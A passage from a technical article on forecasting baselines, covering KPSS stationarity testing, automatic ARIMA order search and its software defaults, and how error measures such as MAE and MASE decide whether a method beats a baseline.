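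Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggested using their test together with a unit-root test. Amano and van Norden found that this reduces wrong conclusions, but often by giving no conclusion. For stationary series of 50 observations, the KPSS and Dickey-Fuller tests agreed on a unit root 28% of the time and on stationarity 10% of the time, and conflicted in the remaining 62%. When the tests conflict, one reasonable option is to average the forecasts from the differenced and undifferenced models, as in Hansen's simulations.

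### Critical values for short series

The usual critical values hold for very long series, and later researchers have simulated exact ones for short series. For 50 observations, Kagalwala gives 0.351, 0.462 and 0.724 at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels, which are almost the same as the standard values.

Jönsson (2006), in *Testing Stationarity in Small and Medium-Sized Samples when Disturbances are Serially Correlated*, also allowed the critical values to depend on L, and fitted a formula to simulations for 20 to 100 observations. The formula gives a 5% critical value of about 0.45 for both 50 and 100 observations with the lags that `ndiffs` uses, and about 0.39 for 50 observations with ten lags. Keeping 0.463 therefore makes very little difference to a forecaster who uses `ndiffs`.

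These corrections don't address the larger problem, which is that the test rejects stationarity too often when a series is stationary but persistent. In Jönsson's simulations at the 10% level, the constant-mean test rejected stationarity about 10% of the time with 50 observations of white noise. With an AR coefficient of 0.8, it rejected 41% of the time using the short Schwert lag and 21% using the long one. With 20 observations, an AR coefficient of 0.4 and the short lag, it rejected 17.3% of the time with either the standard or the corrected critical values.

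Corrected critical values matter much more for the trend version. With 20 observations of white noise around a line and the long Schwert lag, the test rejected every time at the standard critical value. With 50 observations, it rejected 26% of the time. Jönsson then tested consumption per head in 22 OECD countries, with a trend and a deliberately generous lag limit. Switching to corrected critical values reversed the conclusion for at least nine of them.

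A different remedy is to simulate critical values from a model fitted to the series itself, which is known as bootstrapping. Morley, Panovska and Sinclair (2008), in *A Likelihood Ratio Test of Stationarity*, did this for models of US output, unemployment, prices and employment. With the standard critical values, the test rejected stationarity far too often. Bootstrapping reduced these errors, but the test then detected many fewer of the series that had a unit root. They propose another test that performed better in their simulations, though it requires fitting a full model with separate permanent and temporary components.

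### What a wrong choice costs

A wrong decision about stationarity matters to a forecaster only as far as it makes the forecasts worse. Suppose the test differences an AR(1) series with φ = 0.85, and the forecaster then uses the last value. The cost formula for the naive forecast, $\sqrt{2/(1+\phi^h)}$, gives the increase in MAE over the best attainable forecast:

| Horizon | 1 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
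| Extra MAE | 4% | 15% | 32% |

Adding one AR term for the changes recovers almost none of the accuracy lost by differencing, because successive changes in such a series have a correlation of only −0.075. The one-step figure overstates the practical loss, since the alternative is an AR model with estimated coefficients. With 50 rows of data, estimation error removes about half of that model's advantage, leaving a difference of about 2% in MAE. The KPSS test's tendency to lead to differencing of persistent stationary series therefore does little harm at short horizons, but the harm can be serious twelve steps ahead.

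Failing to difference a random walk reduces accuracy by a similar amount, because the AR forecasts return to the fitted mean. Suppose the fitted AR weight is 0.95 and the last value lies six standard deviations of the shocks from that mean, a typical distance after 100 steps. The MAE is then about 4% above the best attainable one step ahead and 30% above it twelve steps ahead.

Differencing once too often can be much worse. If a forecaster differences a random walk twice and adds no other terms, the forecast continues the latest change indefinitely. At h steps ahead, its MAE is √(1 + h) times the best attainable, or 1.4 times at one step and 3.6 times at twelve. On the example series, this method forecasts 19 and 21, with an MAE of 3.0. The changes of a random walk are white noise, so a KPSS test at the 5% level will indicate a second difference for about one random walk in twenty. An ARIMA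 model can recover most of the lost accuracy by giving a large negative weight to its past error, if it estimates that weight well. A pure AR model of the twice-differenced series needs many lags to do the same.

The KPSS test can't detect over-differencing, because it rejects only for large values and over-differencing makes the statistic small. The correlation between neighbouring changes is a better guide. Differencing white noise doubles its variance and produces a lag-1 correlation of −0.5, so a correlation near or below −0.5 after differencing is a warning sign. In the example series it is −0.67. This agrees with the result of the trend version of the test and suggests that a straight line with noise describes those eight values at least as well as a random walk with drift.

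### Does testing first improve forecasts?

Instead of testing, a forecaster could always difference or never difference. Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared both strategies with testing first for an AR(1) process around a trend, varying the sample size, forecast horizon and persistence of the series. Testing first routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always differencing, but it improved on never differencing only under certain conditions, which the paper describes.

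Hansen's results suggest a reason for the conditions, since imposing a unit root can make forecasts more accurate even when the series is stationary. A test helps if it identifies the cases where imposing a unit root improves accuracy, which aren't the same as the cases where the series has one.

Diebold and Kilian's result concerns tests with a unit root as the null hypothesis. Hyndman's blog post has more direct evidence for the KPSS test. He fitted automatic ARIMA models to data from the M3 forecasting competition, using the KPSS, Dickey-Fuller and Phillips-Perron tests in turn, and the KPSS test led to the best forecasts. R's default is based on that comparison. The post doesn't report the size of the difference.

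Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, measured the effect of always differencing on a much larger scale. They applied 11 forecasting methods to about 29,000 series from the later M4 competition, most of them quarterly. They ran each method on data prepared in 16 ways, using every combination of a variance-stabilising transformation, first differencing, seasonal differencing and scaling. They mainly measured error with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's MAE by the error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the training data. The table compares unprepared data with first differencing alone.

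| Method | No preparation | First differences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on past values | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.23 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| Theta (trend line plus smoothing) | 2.22 | 2.60 |
| MLP (a simple neural network) | 31.88 | 3.10 |
| N-BEATS (a deeper neural network) | 4.65 | 5.91 |
| PatchTST (a transformer network) | 2.77 | 3.16 |
| Chronos2-Synth (pretrained on synthetic series) | 2.29 | 2.09 |

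The first row matters most for AR baselines, because a linear regression on past values is an autoregression. Differencing cut its error by 21%, or by 14% on plain MAE, which gives more weight to series with large values. It also made the regression slightly better than undifferenced automatic ARIMA. A paper that fits an AR model to undifferenced economic series can therefore make its baseline look considerably worse than it needs to be.

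Automatic ARIMA can difference the data itself, so it gained only 5%. This gain suggests that the d it selected was too low for some series. Methods that already model trends, such as exponential smoothing and Theta, got worse. Applying both first and seasonal differences to every series increased the error of linear regression to 3.13 and that of Theta to 4.47, because many series aren't seasonal and the extra differencing only adds noise.

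Galindo Padilha and colleagues also report how well each method would do with the best of the 16 preparations for every series. The MASE of linear regression would fall from 2.87 to 1.48 and that of ARIMA from 2.35 to 1.38. No forecaster could achieve these figures, because choosing the best preparation for each series requires knowing the results. The best of 16 noisy scores will also look good even if the preparations are equally useful. The study shows that AR baselines need differencing on this type of data, but it doesn't show how much of the possible gain the KPSS test captures, because it compared fixed preparations and did not test a rule such as `ndiffs`.

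### Level shifts

A series can also fail the KPSS test because its mean changed once. If 100 observations of white noise have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises by δ halfway through, the residuals are mostly negative in the first half and positive in the second, so the partial sums form a deep V. With L = 2, the statistic is about 0.6 for δ = 0.5 and about 1.3 for δ = 1, so even a shift of half a standard deviation typically makes the procedure difference the series. The Dickey-Fuller test also tends not to reject a unit root when the shift is large.

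Whether differencing is a mistake here depends on the size of the shift. The mean of the whole training series misses the current level by δ/2, so its average squared error is 1 + δ²/4. The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, has an average squared error of 2 whatever the size of the shift. It therefore does better than the mean only when the shift is larger than about two standard deviations. An average of the observations since the shift would beat both, if the forecaster knew when the shift happened.

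A shift near the end of the series is more dangerous because the test may not detect it. If the mean rises by three standard deviations for only the last five of the 100 observations, the statistic is around 0.41, just below the critical value. The procedure may then return d = 0, and the model's long-range forecasts will return to a mean almost three standard deviations too low. The naive forecast adjusts to the new level after one observation. This is one reason to report a naive forecast beside an ARIMA baseline even when the KPSS test does not reject stationarity.

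## ARIMA models and automatic order search

An ARIMA model combines lagged values and differencing with weights on past forecast errors. Let $w_t$ be the series after d rounds of differencing. The ARIMA(p,d,q) model is

$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$$

The θ terms are called moving-average (MA) terms, although they weight past shocks rather than average the series. "Integrated" refers to adding up the forecast changes to get a forecast of the level.

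R puts plus signs in front of the θs in this equation, and Box and Jenkins put minus signs, so the same model can have θ = −0.6 in one program and 0.6 in another. In a model with d = 1, R reports the "drift", the average change per period, which equals c only if the model has no AR terms.

To forecast, the software sets future shocks to zero, uses the model's own one-step errors for past shocks, and uses earlier forecasts in place of values nobody has observed yet. The long-range shape of the forecast depends only on d and the constant:

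| d | Constant | Long-range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Returns to the mean |
| 1 | No | Levels off |
| 1 | Yes | Straight line with the average slope of the past |
| 2 | No | Straight line with a slope set by recent changes |

With d = 2 and a constant, the forecasts would follow a quadratic curve, so automatic procedures leave the constant out.

### What the moving-average terms add

MA terms are most useful on differenced data, because they let part of a shock last and the rest disappear. The simplest case is ARIMA(0,1,1):

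$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

With θ = −0.6, a shock of 10 immediately raises the series by 10. At the next step, 6 of that increase disappears and the other 4 is permanent. Monthly sales with occasional one-off orders might behave like this.

The naive forecast carries the whole of the last shock forward. The best forecast has an error variance of $\sigma^2[1+(h-1)(1+\theta)^2]$ at horizon h, and the naive forecast adds $\theta^2\sigma^2$ to that. With normal shocks, the naive forecast's MAE exceeds the best attainable by these amounts:

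| θ | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| −0.6 | 17% | 12% | 6% |
| −0.9 | 35% | 34% | 32% |

On a random walk with temporary noise, the naive forecast's error relative to ARIMA's shrinks as the horizon lengthens, whereas on a mean-reverting series it grows. An ARIMA baseline that beats the naive forecast mainly at short horizons has therefore probably filtered out temporary noise.

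A pure AR model needs many lags to approximate a moving-average term, as with the wage and price series in Marcellino, Stock and Watson's comparison. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = −0.8, the best forecast puts 59% of its weight on the latest four values and 93% on the latest twelve.

### Simple methods as special cases

Several simple forecasts are ARIMA models with particular orders. This table adds the seasonal naive forecast to the list in Robert Nau's 2014 Duke University lecture notes.

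| Model | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,0,0) with constant | Historical mean |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | Naive |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) with constant | Drift |
| ARIMA(p,0,0) with constant | AR(p) |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) | Simple exponential smoothing |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) with constant | Simple exponential smoothing with a linear trend |
| ARIMA(0,2,2) | Exponential smoothing with a changing trend (Holt's method) |
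| Seasonal difference only | Seasonal naive |

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new value. The ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast is the last value plus θ times the last error, $y_T + \theta(y_T - \hat y_T)$, which rearranges to

$$\hat y_{T+1} = (1+\theta)\,y_T - \theta\,\hat y_T$$

The new forecast is a weighted average of the last value and the previous forecast. The online course notes *ARIMA Models* give the correspondence θ = α − 1, where α is the smoothing weight, and state that the forecast is the same at every horizon. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10, smoothing the example series gives a forecast of 15.9 for both held-out periods. The MAE is 1.13, slightly worse than the naive forecast's 1.0, because the smoothed level lags behind the rising series.

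Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, call it a myth that ARIMA models are more general than exponential smoothing. Nonlinear smoothing methods, such as those in which seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level, have no ARIMA equivalent. An ARIMA baseline therefore doesn't make an exponential smoothing baseline redundant.

### Choosing the orders by eye

Box and Jenkins chose p and q from two plots of the differenced series. The autocorrelation function (ACF) shows the correlation between values k steps apart. The partial autocorrelation function (PACF) shows the correlation left after accounting for shorter lags, which is the weight on lag k in a regression on lags 1 to k. According to MathWorks' *Select ARIMA Model for Time Series Using Box-Jenkins Methodology*, the PACF of an AR series cuts off after a few lags while its ACF decays gradually, and an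 MA series has the opposite pattern.

| Series | Plot | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.6 | ACF | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| | PACF | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MA(1), θ = −0.6 | ACF | −0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PACF | −0.44 | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.08 |

These are the theoretical values. With 100 observations, an estimate has to lie outside about ±0.2 to stand out from noise. The MA(1) series would often show two spikes outside that range in its PACF and one in its ACF, and an analyst could reasonably read it as an AR(2).

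After a first guess, the analyst fits the model, looks for remaining spikes in the residuals and adds or removes one term at a time. The Duke University notes recommend keeping p + q at 3 or less and usually avoiding models with both AR and MA terms. One reason to avoid mixing them is that they can cancel each other out. An ARIMA(1,0,1) with θ = −φ is white noise around a mean, whatever the value of φ.

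The notes also give two checks on d. If the AR weights add up to about 0.95 or more, the series may need another difference. If the MA weights, written with Box and Jenkins's minus signs, add up to more than 0.95, the analyst may have differenced once too often. The second check works because differencing white noise gives $\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$, an MA(1) with a weight of exactly one.

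Hyndman and Khandakar wanted an automatic procedure for businesses that forecast over a thousand product lines every month, often without anyone trained in time series. Earlier researchers had automated parts of the work. Hannan and Rissanen published a method for stationary series in 1982, and Gómez and Maravall's TRAMO program searched for the seasonal model with the lowest BIC. Commercial programs such as Forecast Pro used unpublished algorithms.

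### The Hyndman-Khandakar algorithm

Hyndman and Khandakar choose d with repeated KPSS tests, then hold it fixed and choose p, q and the constant with an information criterion. They decided against a version of AIC that allows comparison across values of d, because it tended to result in differencing too often. They preferred KPSS to the Dickey-Fuller test for the same reason. In Amano and van Norden's simulations, however, KPSS had this advantage in short samples, but the advantage had reversed by 200 observations.

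For a non-seasonal series, the search has these steps:

1. Choose d by repeated KPSS tests.
2. Fit ARIMA(2,d,2), ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0) and ARIMA(0,d,1), with a constant unless d = 2. The model with the lowest score becomes the current model.
3. Fit models close to the current one, by changing p or q by one, changing both by one, or adding or removing the constant.
4. Whenever a model has a lower score, make it the current model and return to step 3.
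5. Stop when no neighbour has a lower score.

The search discards any model whose fitting routine fails, on the assumption that hard-to-fit models are probably poor. It also discards models that are nearly non-stationary or non-invertible. In an invertible model, the forecaster can recover the shocks from past values using weights that shrink with age. In an MA(1) model with θ = −1, the weights don't shrink, so the oldest value counts as much as the newest.

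The formal check is that all roots of the AR and MA polynomials should be larger than 1 in absolute value. For a model with one AR term, the root is 1/φ, so requiring an absolute value of at least 1.01 excludes values of φ beyond about ±0.99. At least one model always passes, because ARIMA(0,d,0) has no roots to check.

The algorithm has changed since 2008. The next table compares the version in the article with the March 2026 source code of R's `auto.arima` function, in Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R*.

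| | 2008 article | March 2026 code |
|---|---|---|
| Score | AIC | AICc |
| Starting models | 4 | 5 |
| Possible moves from a seasonal model | 13 | 17 |
| Smallest root allowed | 1.001 | 1.01 |
| Largest p and q | 5 | 5, or a third of the series length if smaller |
| Largest number of models | No limit | 94 |

The fifth starting model is ARIMA(0,d,0) without a constant. For d = 1 this is the naive forecast, so the search now always considers it. The extra moves raise p and lower q, or the reverse. According to the package's changelog, *forecast 9.0.2*, version 3.17 switched to AICc, which may change the selected model for very short series.

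### A search step by step

Suppose a series has 101 observations and the KPSS test has chosen d = 1. With the invented scores below, the current R code would fit 13 models in this order:

| Step | Model | AICc | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1,2) with drift | 299.4 | Yes |
| 2 | (0,1,0) with drift | 313.9 | |
| 3 | (1,1,0) with drift | 300.9 | |
| 4 | (0,1,1) with drift | 296.3 | Yes |
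| 5 | (0,1,0) | 312.0 | |
| 6 | (1,1,1) with drift | 298.0 | |
| 7 | (0,1,2) with drift | 297.8 | |
| 8 | (1,1,2) with drift | 299.5 | |
| 9 | (0,1,1) | 295.0 | Yes |
| 10 | (1,1,1) | 296.8 | |
| 11 | (0,1,2) | 296.5 | |
| 12 | (1,1,0) | 299.3 | |
| 13 | (1,1,2) | 298.2 | |

ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift has the lowest score of the five starting models. None of its new neighbours with drift scores lower, but the same model without drift does. The search then tries the neighbours without drift, finds nothing better and stops at ARIMA(0,1,1) without drift, which is simple exponential smoothing. An exhaustive search over p + q ≤ 5, with and without drift, would fit 42 models.

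Three other models score within 2 points of the selected one, so a few new observations could change which model is selected. Switching between the models from steps 4 and 9 matters most at long horizons, because the drift adds the same amount to the forecast for each further period.

The current code has a gap that affects baselines. If the driftless random walk is the best of the five starting models, the code keeps searching only among models with drift. For a non-seasonal series, the only one it hasn't already fitted is ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift. Unless that model is better, the search stops and never fits ARIMA(0,1,1) or ARIMA(1,1,0) without drift. The loss of accuracy is usually small. With 100 changes and no true drift, the search misses simple exponential smoothing only if the MA term raises twice the log-likelihood by between about 2 and 4. This corresponds to a θ of around −0.2 at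 most, where the naive forecast's MAE is about 2% above the best attainable.

On the eight-value example series, the KPSS test gives d = 1 and R limits p and q to 2. The choice then depends on the score:

| Model | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| (0,1,0) with drift | 27.6 | 30.6 |
| (1,1,0) with drift | 24.7 | 32.7 |

R uses AICc and returns the naive forecast, which has an MAE of 1.0 on the held-out values. AIC ranks the three models in the opposite order, and ARIMA(1,1,0) with drift has an MAE of about 0.8. R rejects ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift because its likelihood is highest at θ = −1. That is a sign of over-differencing, but the algorithm can't switch to a straight line with noise because it has already fixed d.

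### Seasonal models

A seasonal ARIMA model, written ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)$_m$, adds terms at multiples of the season length m. It has P seasonal AR terms, Q seasonal MA terms and D seasonal differences, each of which subtracts the value one season earlier. With B as the operator that shifts a series back one step, so that $By_t = y_{t-1}$, the model is

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\, y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

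where φ, θ, Φ and Θ are polynomials containing the weights. Because the polynomials multiply, the two kinds of term interact. For example, a monthly model with one ordinary and one seasonal AR term is

$$y_t = c + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \Phi\,y_{t-12} - \phi\Phi\,y_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t$$

The algorithm chooses D first and then runs the KPSS tests on the seasonally differenced series. Hyndman and Khandakar chose D with the Canova-Hansen test, whose null hypothesis is that the seasonal pattern is stable. If the test doesn't reject it, D is 0 and seasonal AR and MA terms model the pattern. Since version 8.3, R's forecast package has instead measured how strong the seasonality is. It splits the series into a trend, a seasonal part S and a remainder R, and computes

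$$F = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(S+R)}\right)$$

`auto.arima` takes a seasonal difference if the seasonal strength F exceeds 0.64. If the seasonal part S and the remainder R are uncorrelated, this happens when the standard deviation of S is more than about 1.3 times that of R. According to RDocumentation, the threshold is based on how well `auto.arima` did on M3 forecasting competition data.

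A strong seasonal pattern that never changes gives D = 0 under the older Canova-Hansen test but D = 1 under the newer strength rule. Seasonal differencing then brings last year's noise into the forecast, though a seasonal MA term can remove most of it. The strength rule is a heuristic tuned on business and economic series, so its 0.64 threshold may not be the best for, say, hourly sensor data.

The example series shows why a procedure also needs a minimum history. If its values were quarterly, every seasonal difference would be 4, and the model would fit the training data perfectly. It would forecast 18 and 20, with an MAE of 2.0, twice that of the naive forecast. R avoids this by setting D to 0 when a series has two seasons of data or fewer. It also allows seasonal AR and MA terms only when there are at least three seasons. A monthly series with 24 values therefore gets a model with no seasonality,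 as does a weekly series with a yearly cycle and 104 values. A seasonal naive forecast needs only one season of data, so it's worth reporting next to ARIMA on short series.

### Shortcuts for long series

Fitting by maximum likelihood is slow for long series and long seasons. When a series has more than 150 observations or a season longer than 12, R searches with a faster method that minimises the sum of squared one-step errors and approximates the AICc. It then refits the model with the best approximate score by maximum likelihood, without recomputing the scores of close competitors. If that model fails the root check, R moves to the next one in the approximate ranking.

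A separate option, `truncate`, which is off by default, makes R choose the orders using only the most recent observations. R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series* recommends turning off the approximation and the stepwise search when there is only one series to analyse and time to spare.

These settings have also changed. An older help page, *auto.arima*, describes an approximation that starts at 100 observations and uses the OCSB seasonal unit-root test to choose D. Two papers that both used R's defaults may therefore have used different procedures.

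### Same name, different procedure

Two R packages, forecast and its successor fable, and two Python packages, statsforecast and pmdarima, offer versions of this algorithm. Their defaults are as follows:

| | forecast | fable | statsforecast | pmdarima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | AICc | AICc | AICc | AIC |
| Rule for d | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS |
| Rule for D | Strength | Strength | Strength | OCSB test |
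| Largest p and q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest P and Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Search | Stepwise, up to 94 models | Stepwise, p + q + P + Q at most 6 | Stepwise, up to 94 models | Stepwise |
| Season length if the user doesn't set it | Stored with the data | Taken from the dates | 1 | 1 |

The fable help page *unitroot_options* confirms the 5% KPSS test and the 0.64 threshold. The statsforecast column is based on Nixtla's *module statsforecast.arima*, and the pmdarima column is based on sktime's *AutoARIMA*, which wraps pmdarima.

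The last row matters most because the default season length of 1 means no seasonality. A user who passes monthly data to either Python package without setting the season length gets a non-seasonal model. The code runs normally, and the paper can still truthfully report an "AutoARIMA" baseline.

The OCSB test, which pmdarima uses to choose D, has a seasonal unit root as its null hypothesis, so it tends to favour seasonal differencing when the data are uninformative.

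Other programs differ more. The Python package durbyn, documented by the TAF Society, also has an `AutoARIMA` function, but by default it chooses d with the augmented Dickey-Fuller test. Minitab's *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model* requires every candidate to have at least one AR or MA term, so the search can never select the naive forecast, even for a pure random walk.

### Ways to weaken an ARIMA baseline

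A researcher can make an ARIMA baseline too easy to beat without intending to. These are the main ways:

- Using the same orders for every series. On a series that follows ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.9, an ARIMA(1,1,0) has a one-step MAE 17% above the best attainable, even with a perfectly estimated weight.
- Leaving out seasonality, by using a non-seasonal model or the wrong season length.
- Leaving out the drift on series that grow steadily. The resulting error increases in proportion to the horizon.
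- Choosing the orders once, on the first and shortest training window. Missing a lag with a weight of 0.1 adds only about 1% to the one-step squared error. A wrong d is more harmful because it affects every later origin.
- Shortening the history, for example to match the input length of a neural network. For a model with five coefficients, cutting the data from 500 observations to 50 raises the one-step MAE by about 4%. It can also remove the seasonal terms, since R needs three full seasons to include them.
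- Not updating the model with new data. It is usually acceptable to keep old coefficients for a while if the model still receives each new observation. It isn't acceptable to forecast the whole test period from a single origin while the competing method sees the actual values up to the previous step. On a random walk with 100 test values, this makes ARIMA's average MAE 6.7 times as large as it would be with one-step forecasts.
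- Ignoring the need for a transformation. ARIMA assumes that shocks have a constant size, and Hyndman and Khandakar took logarithms of monthly visitor numbers to Australia before fitting a model. Converting the forecasts back with the plain exponential gives the median, which is the right target for MAE. R's optional bias adjustment gives the mean instead.

Some departures from the usual procedure are reasonable if the researchers describe them. *ERP Event Logs* (Hadian, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) forecasts weekly business measures, such as the number of new orders and the time from order to delivery, 12 weeks ahead. The researchers allowed p and q up to 3, chose d as 0 or 1 with an augmented Dickey-Fuller test, and chose the orders by AIC on the first training window, which had at least 80 weeks. They re-estimated the coefficients at every forecast origin, with origins four weeks apart.

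The description is detailed enough to judge this baseline. The selection used no test data, so the baseline had no unfair advantage. Eighty weeks is too short for a seasonal ARIMA model with a 52-week season, so Hadian and colleagues added a second ARIMA variant that represents the yearly cycle with three pairs of sine and cosine waves. The main weakness is the choice of d. In samples this short, the augmented Dickey-Fuller test leads to differencing most stationary but persistent series, as in Amano and van Norden's simulations. Hadian and colleagues may therefore have differenced many of the business series unnecessarily, and R's usual KPSS procedure would probably have differenced somewhat fewer.

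A paper with an ARIMA baseline should report:

- the software and its version
- the score, the tests for d and D, and the largest orders allowed
- the season length, and any transformation
- whether the search was stepwise or approximate
- how much history each fit used, and how often the researchers chose the orders again and re-estimated the coefficients
- what they did when a fit failed

Two sentences can be enough to describe the ARIMA setup, for example: "We used AutoARIMA from statsforecast (version number) with a season length of 12 and default settings otherwise. At each monthly origin we reselected the orders and re-estimated the coefficients on all earlier data, and we used the seasonal naive forecast for the three series where fitting failed." Reporting how often the search selected each model also helps. If it selected ARIMA(0,1,0) without drift for most series, the ARIMA and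 naive baselines gave nearly the same forecasts, and beating both adds little evidence beyond beating one.

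## Mean absolute error and what counts as beating a baseline

Whether a method beats its baseline depends partly on the error measure, because the forecast that minimizes MAE can differ from the one that minimizes squared error.

### Why MAE favours the median

Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast c by a small amount. The absolute error grows by that amount if the outcome lies below c and shrinks by the same amount if the outcome lies above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the MAE as long as the outcome is more likely to be above c than below it. The MAE is smallest where the two are equally likely, which is the median. For squared error,

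$$E(y-c)^2 = \text{Var}(y) + (E(y)-c)^2$$

which is smallest when c is the mean.

The mean and median are the same when outcomes are symmetric, but sales, prices and case counts are often skewed. If the logarithm of next month's sales is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median, and forecasting the mean gives an MAE 12% higher than forecasting the median. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the MAE is 3% higher.

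A method trained to minimise squared error is at a disadvantage when researchers score it on MAE. Hewamalage and colleagues report seeing papers that train the proposed method on absolute error and its rivals on squared error, then compare them all on MAE. AR and ARIMA baselines can face the same disadvantage, since their usual fitting methods target the mean. The disadvantage isn't always large. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and colleagues in which training on one measure and scoring on another made little difference to accuracy.

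The effect is greatest on series that are mostly zeros. Suppose a shop sells a spare part on three days out of ten, at random, and always sells ten units.

| Forecast | MAE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Mean (3 units) | 4.2 | 21 |
| Last value | 4.2 | 42 |

The all-zero forecast's MAE is 29% lower than the naive forecast's, although it contains no information about demand and would leave the shop with no stock. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared error for such series. A researcher who uses MAE anyway should include the all-zero forecast as a baseline.

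### Relative MAE and MASE

The relative MAE divides a method's MAE by the baseline's MAE on the same held-out values, so a value below 1 means that the method had the smaller error. MASE divides by the average one-step error of the naive forecast on the training data instead:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

For seasonal series, the denominator is usually the mean absolute difference between each value and the one a season earlier. In the example series, the absolute changes are 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, so the denominator is 11/7, or 1.571.

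| Forecast | MAE | Relative MAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Drift | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Historical mean | 3.5 | 3.50 | 2.23 |

The drift forecast has a MASE below 1, but its error is 50% larger than the naive forecast's. All three scores are low because the held-out values happened to be easier to forecast than the training values.

Longer horizons have the opposite effect. The naive forecast's MAE on a random walk grows with the square root of the horizon, while MASE's denominator remains a one-step error. The naive forecast has a MASE of about 3.46 at the twelfth step and 2.44 on average over steps 1 to 12, although no method can do better on that series. On a real series where the naive forecast scores 2.44, a method that scores 2.2 has beaten it by 10%. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't show that a method did worse than the naive forecast, and readers need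 the naive forecast's MASE in the table to judge the score.

A level shift at the forecast origin can also raise every method's MASE above 1. Hewamalage and colleagues add that scores from data sets with different horizons aren't comparable. One remedy is to use h-step naive errors in the denominator, but reporting relative MAE is simpler.

The relative MAE is less stable than the MASE when there are few held-out values. It is infinite if the naive forecast happens to be exactly right on all of them, whereas the MASE denominator is zero only if the training series never changes.

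### Averaging across series

A plain average of MAEs over many series gives the most weight to those with the largest values, so researchers usually average the ratios of a method's MAE to a baseline's. The arithmetic mean of these ratios can be misleading. Suppose a method's MAE is half the naive forecast's on one series and double on another. The mean ratio is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse. Inverting the ratios also gives a mean of 1.25, which makes the naive forecast look 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 either way. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks, uses the geometric mean so that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

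Three invented methods with these relative MAEs show how the summary can decide the winner:

| Method | Series 1 to 3 (each) | Series 4 | Mean | Geometric mean | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 3 |
| B | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

C has the lowest mean, B has the lowest geometric mean, and A has the most first places and the best average rank. B's geometric mean is the lowest because of one series. Hewamalage and colleagues also note this weakness of the geometric mean. Researchers can reduce the influence of such a series by clipping extreme ratios. *fev-bench* clips them to between 0.01 and 100, and *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) clips them to between 0.001 and 5.

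Ranks and win rates avoid the problem of scale but ignore the size of the differences. They also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models by win rate. On single series scored by MAE, ARIMA had a win rate of 43.2% and the seasonal naive forecast 29.4%. Eleven of the 53 models are versions of Chronos, Amazon's family of pretrained forecasters, so beating Chronos raises a method's win rate far more than beating ARIMA does.

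### One marketplace, 24 methods and several winners

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured how much such choices can change a conclusion. Their company, Field Nation, runs a marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and it forecasts the monthly value of the work each customer buys. They compared 24 methods and a plain seasonal naive forecast on 1,887 customers, with data from January 2021 to July 2026. The methods included statistical models, methods for series with many zeros, models trained on all customers at once and six pretrained forecasters. One of the 24 was the company's production method, which takes last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum. They forecast the next six months from each of eight origins three months apart, which gave 11,516 combinations of customer and origin.

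They also forecast the market total, using 19 of the methods and 22 origins. The production method did well on the total and badly on individual customers:

| Level | Production method's rank | Rivals significantly ahead of it | Rivals significantly behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market total | 2nd of 19 | None | 10 |
| Individual customers | 23rd of 25 | 19 | 4 |

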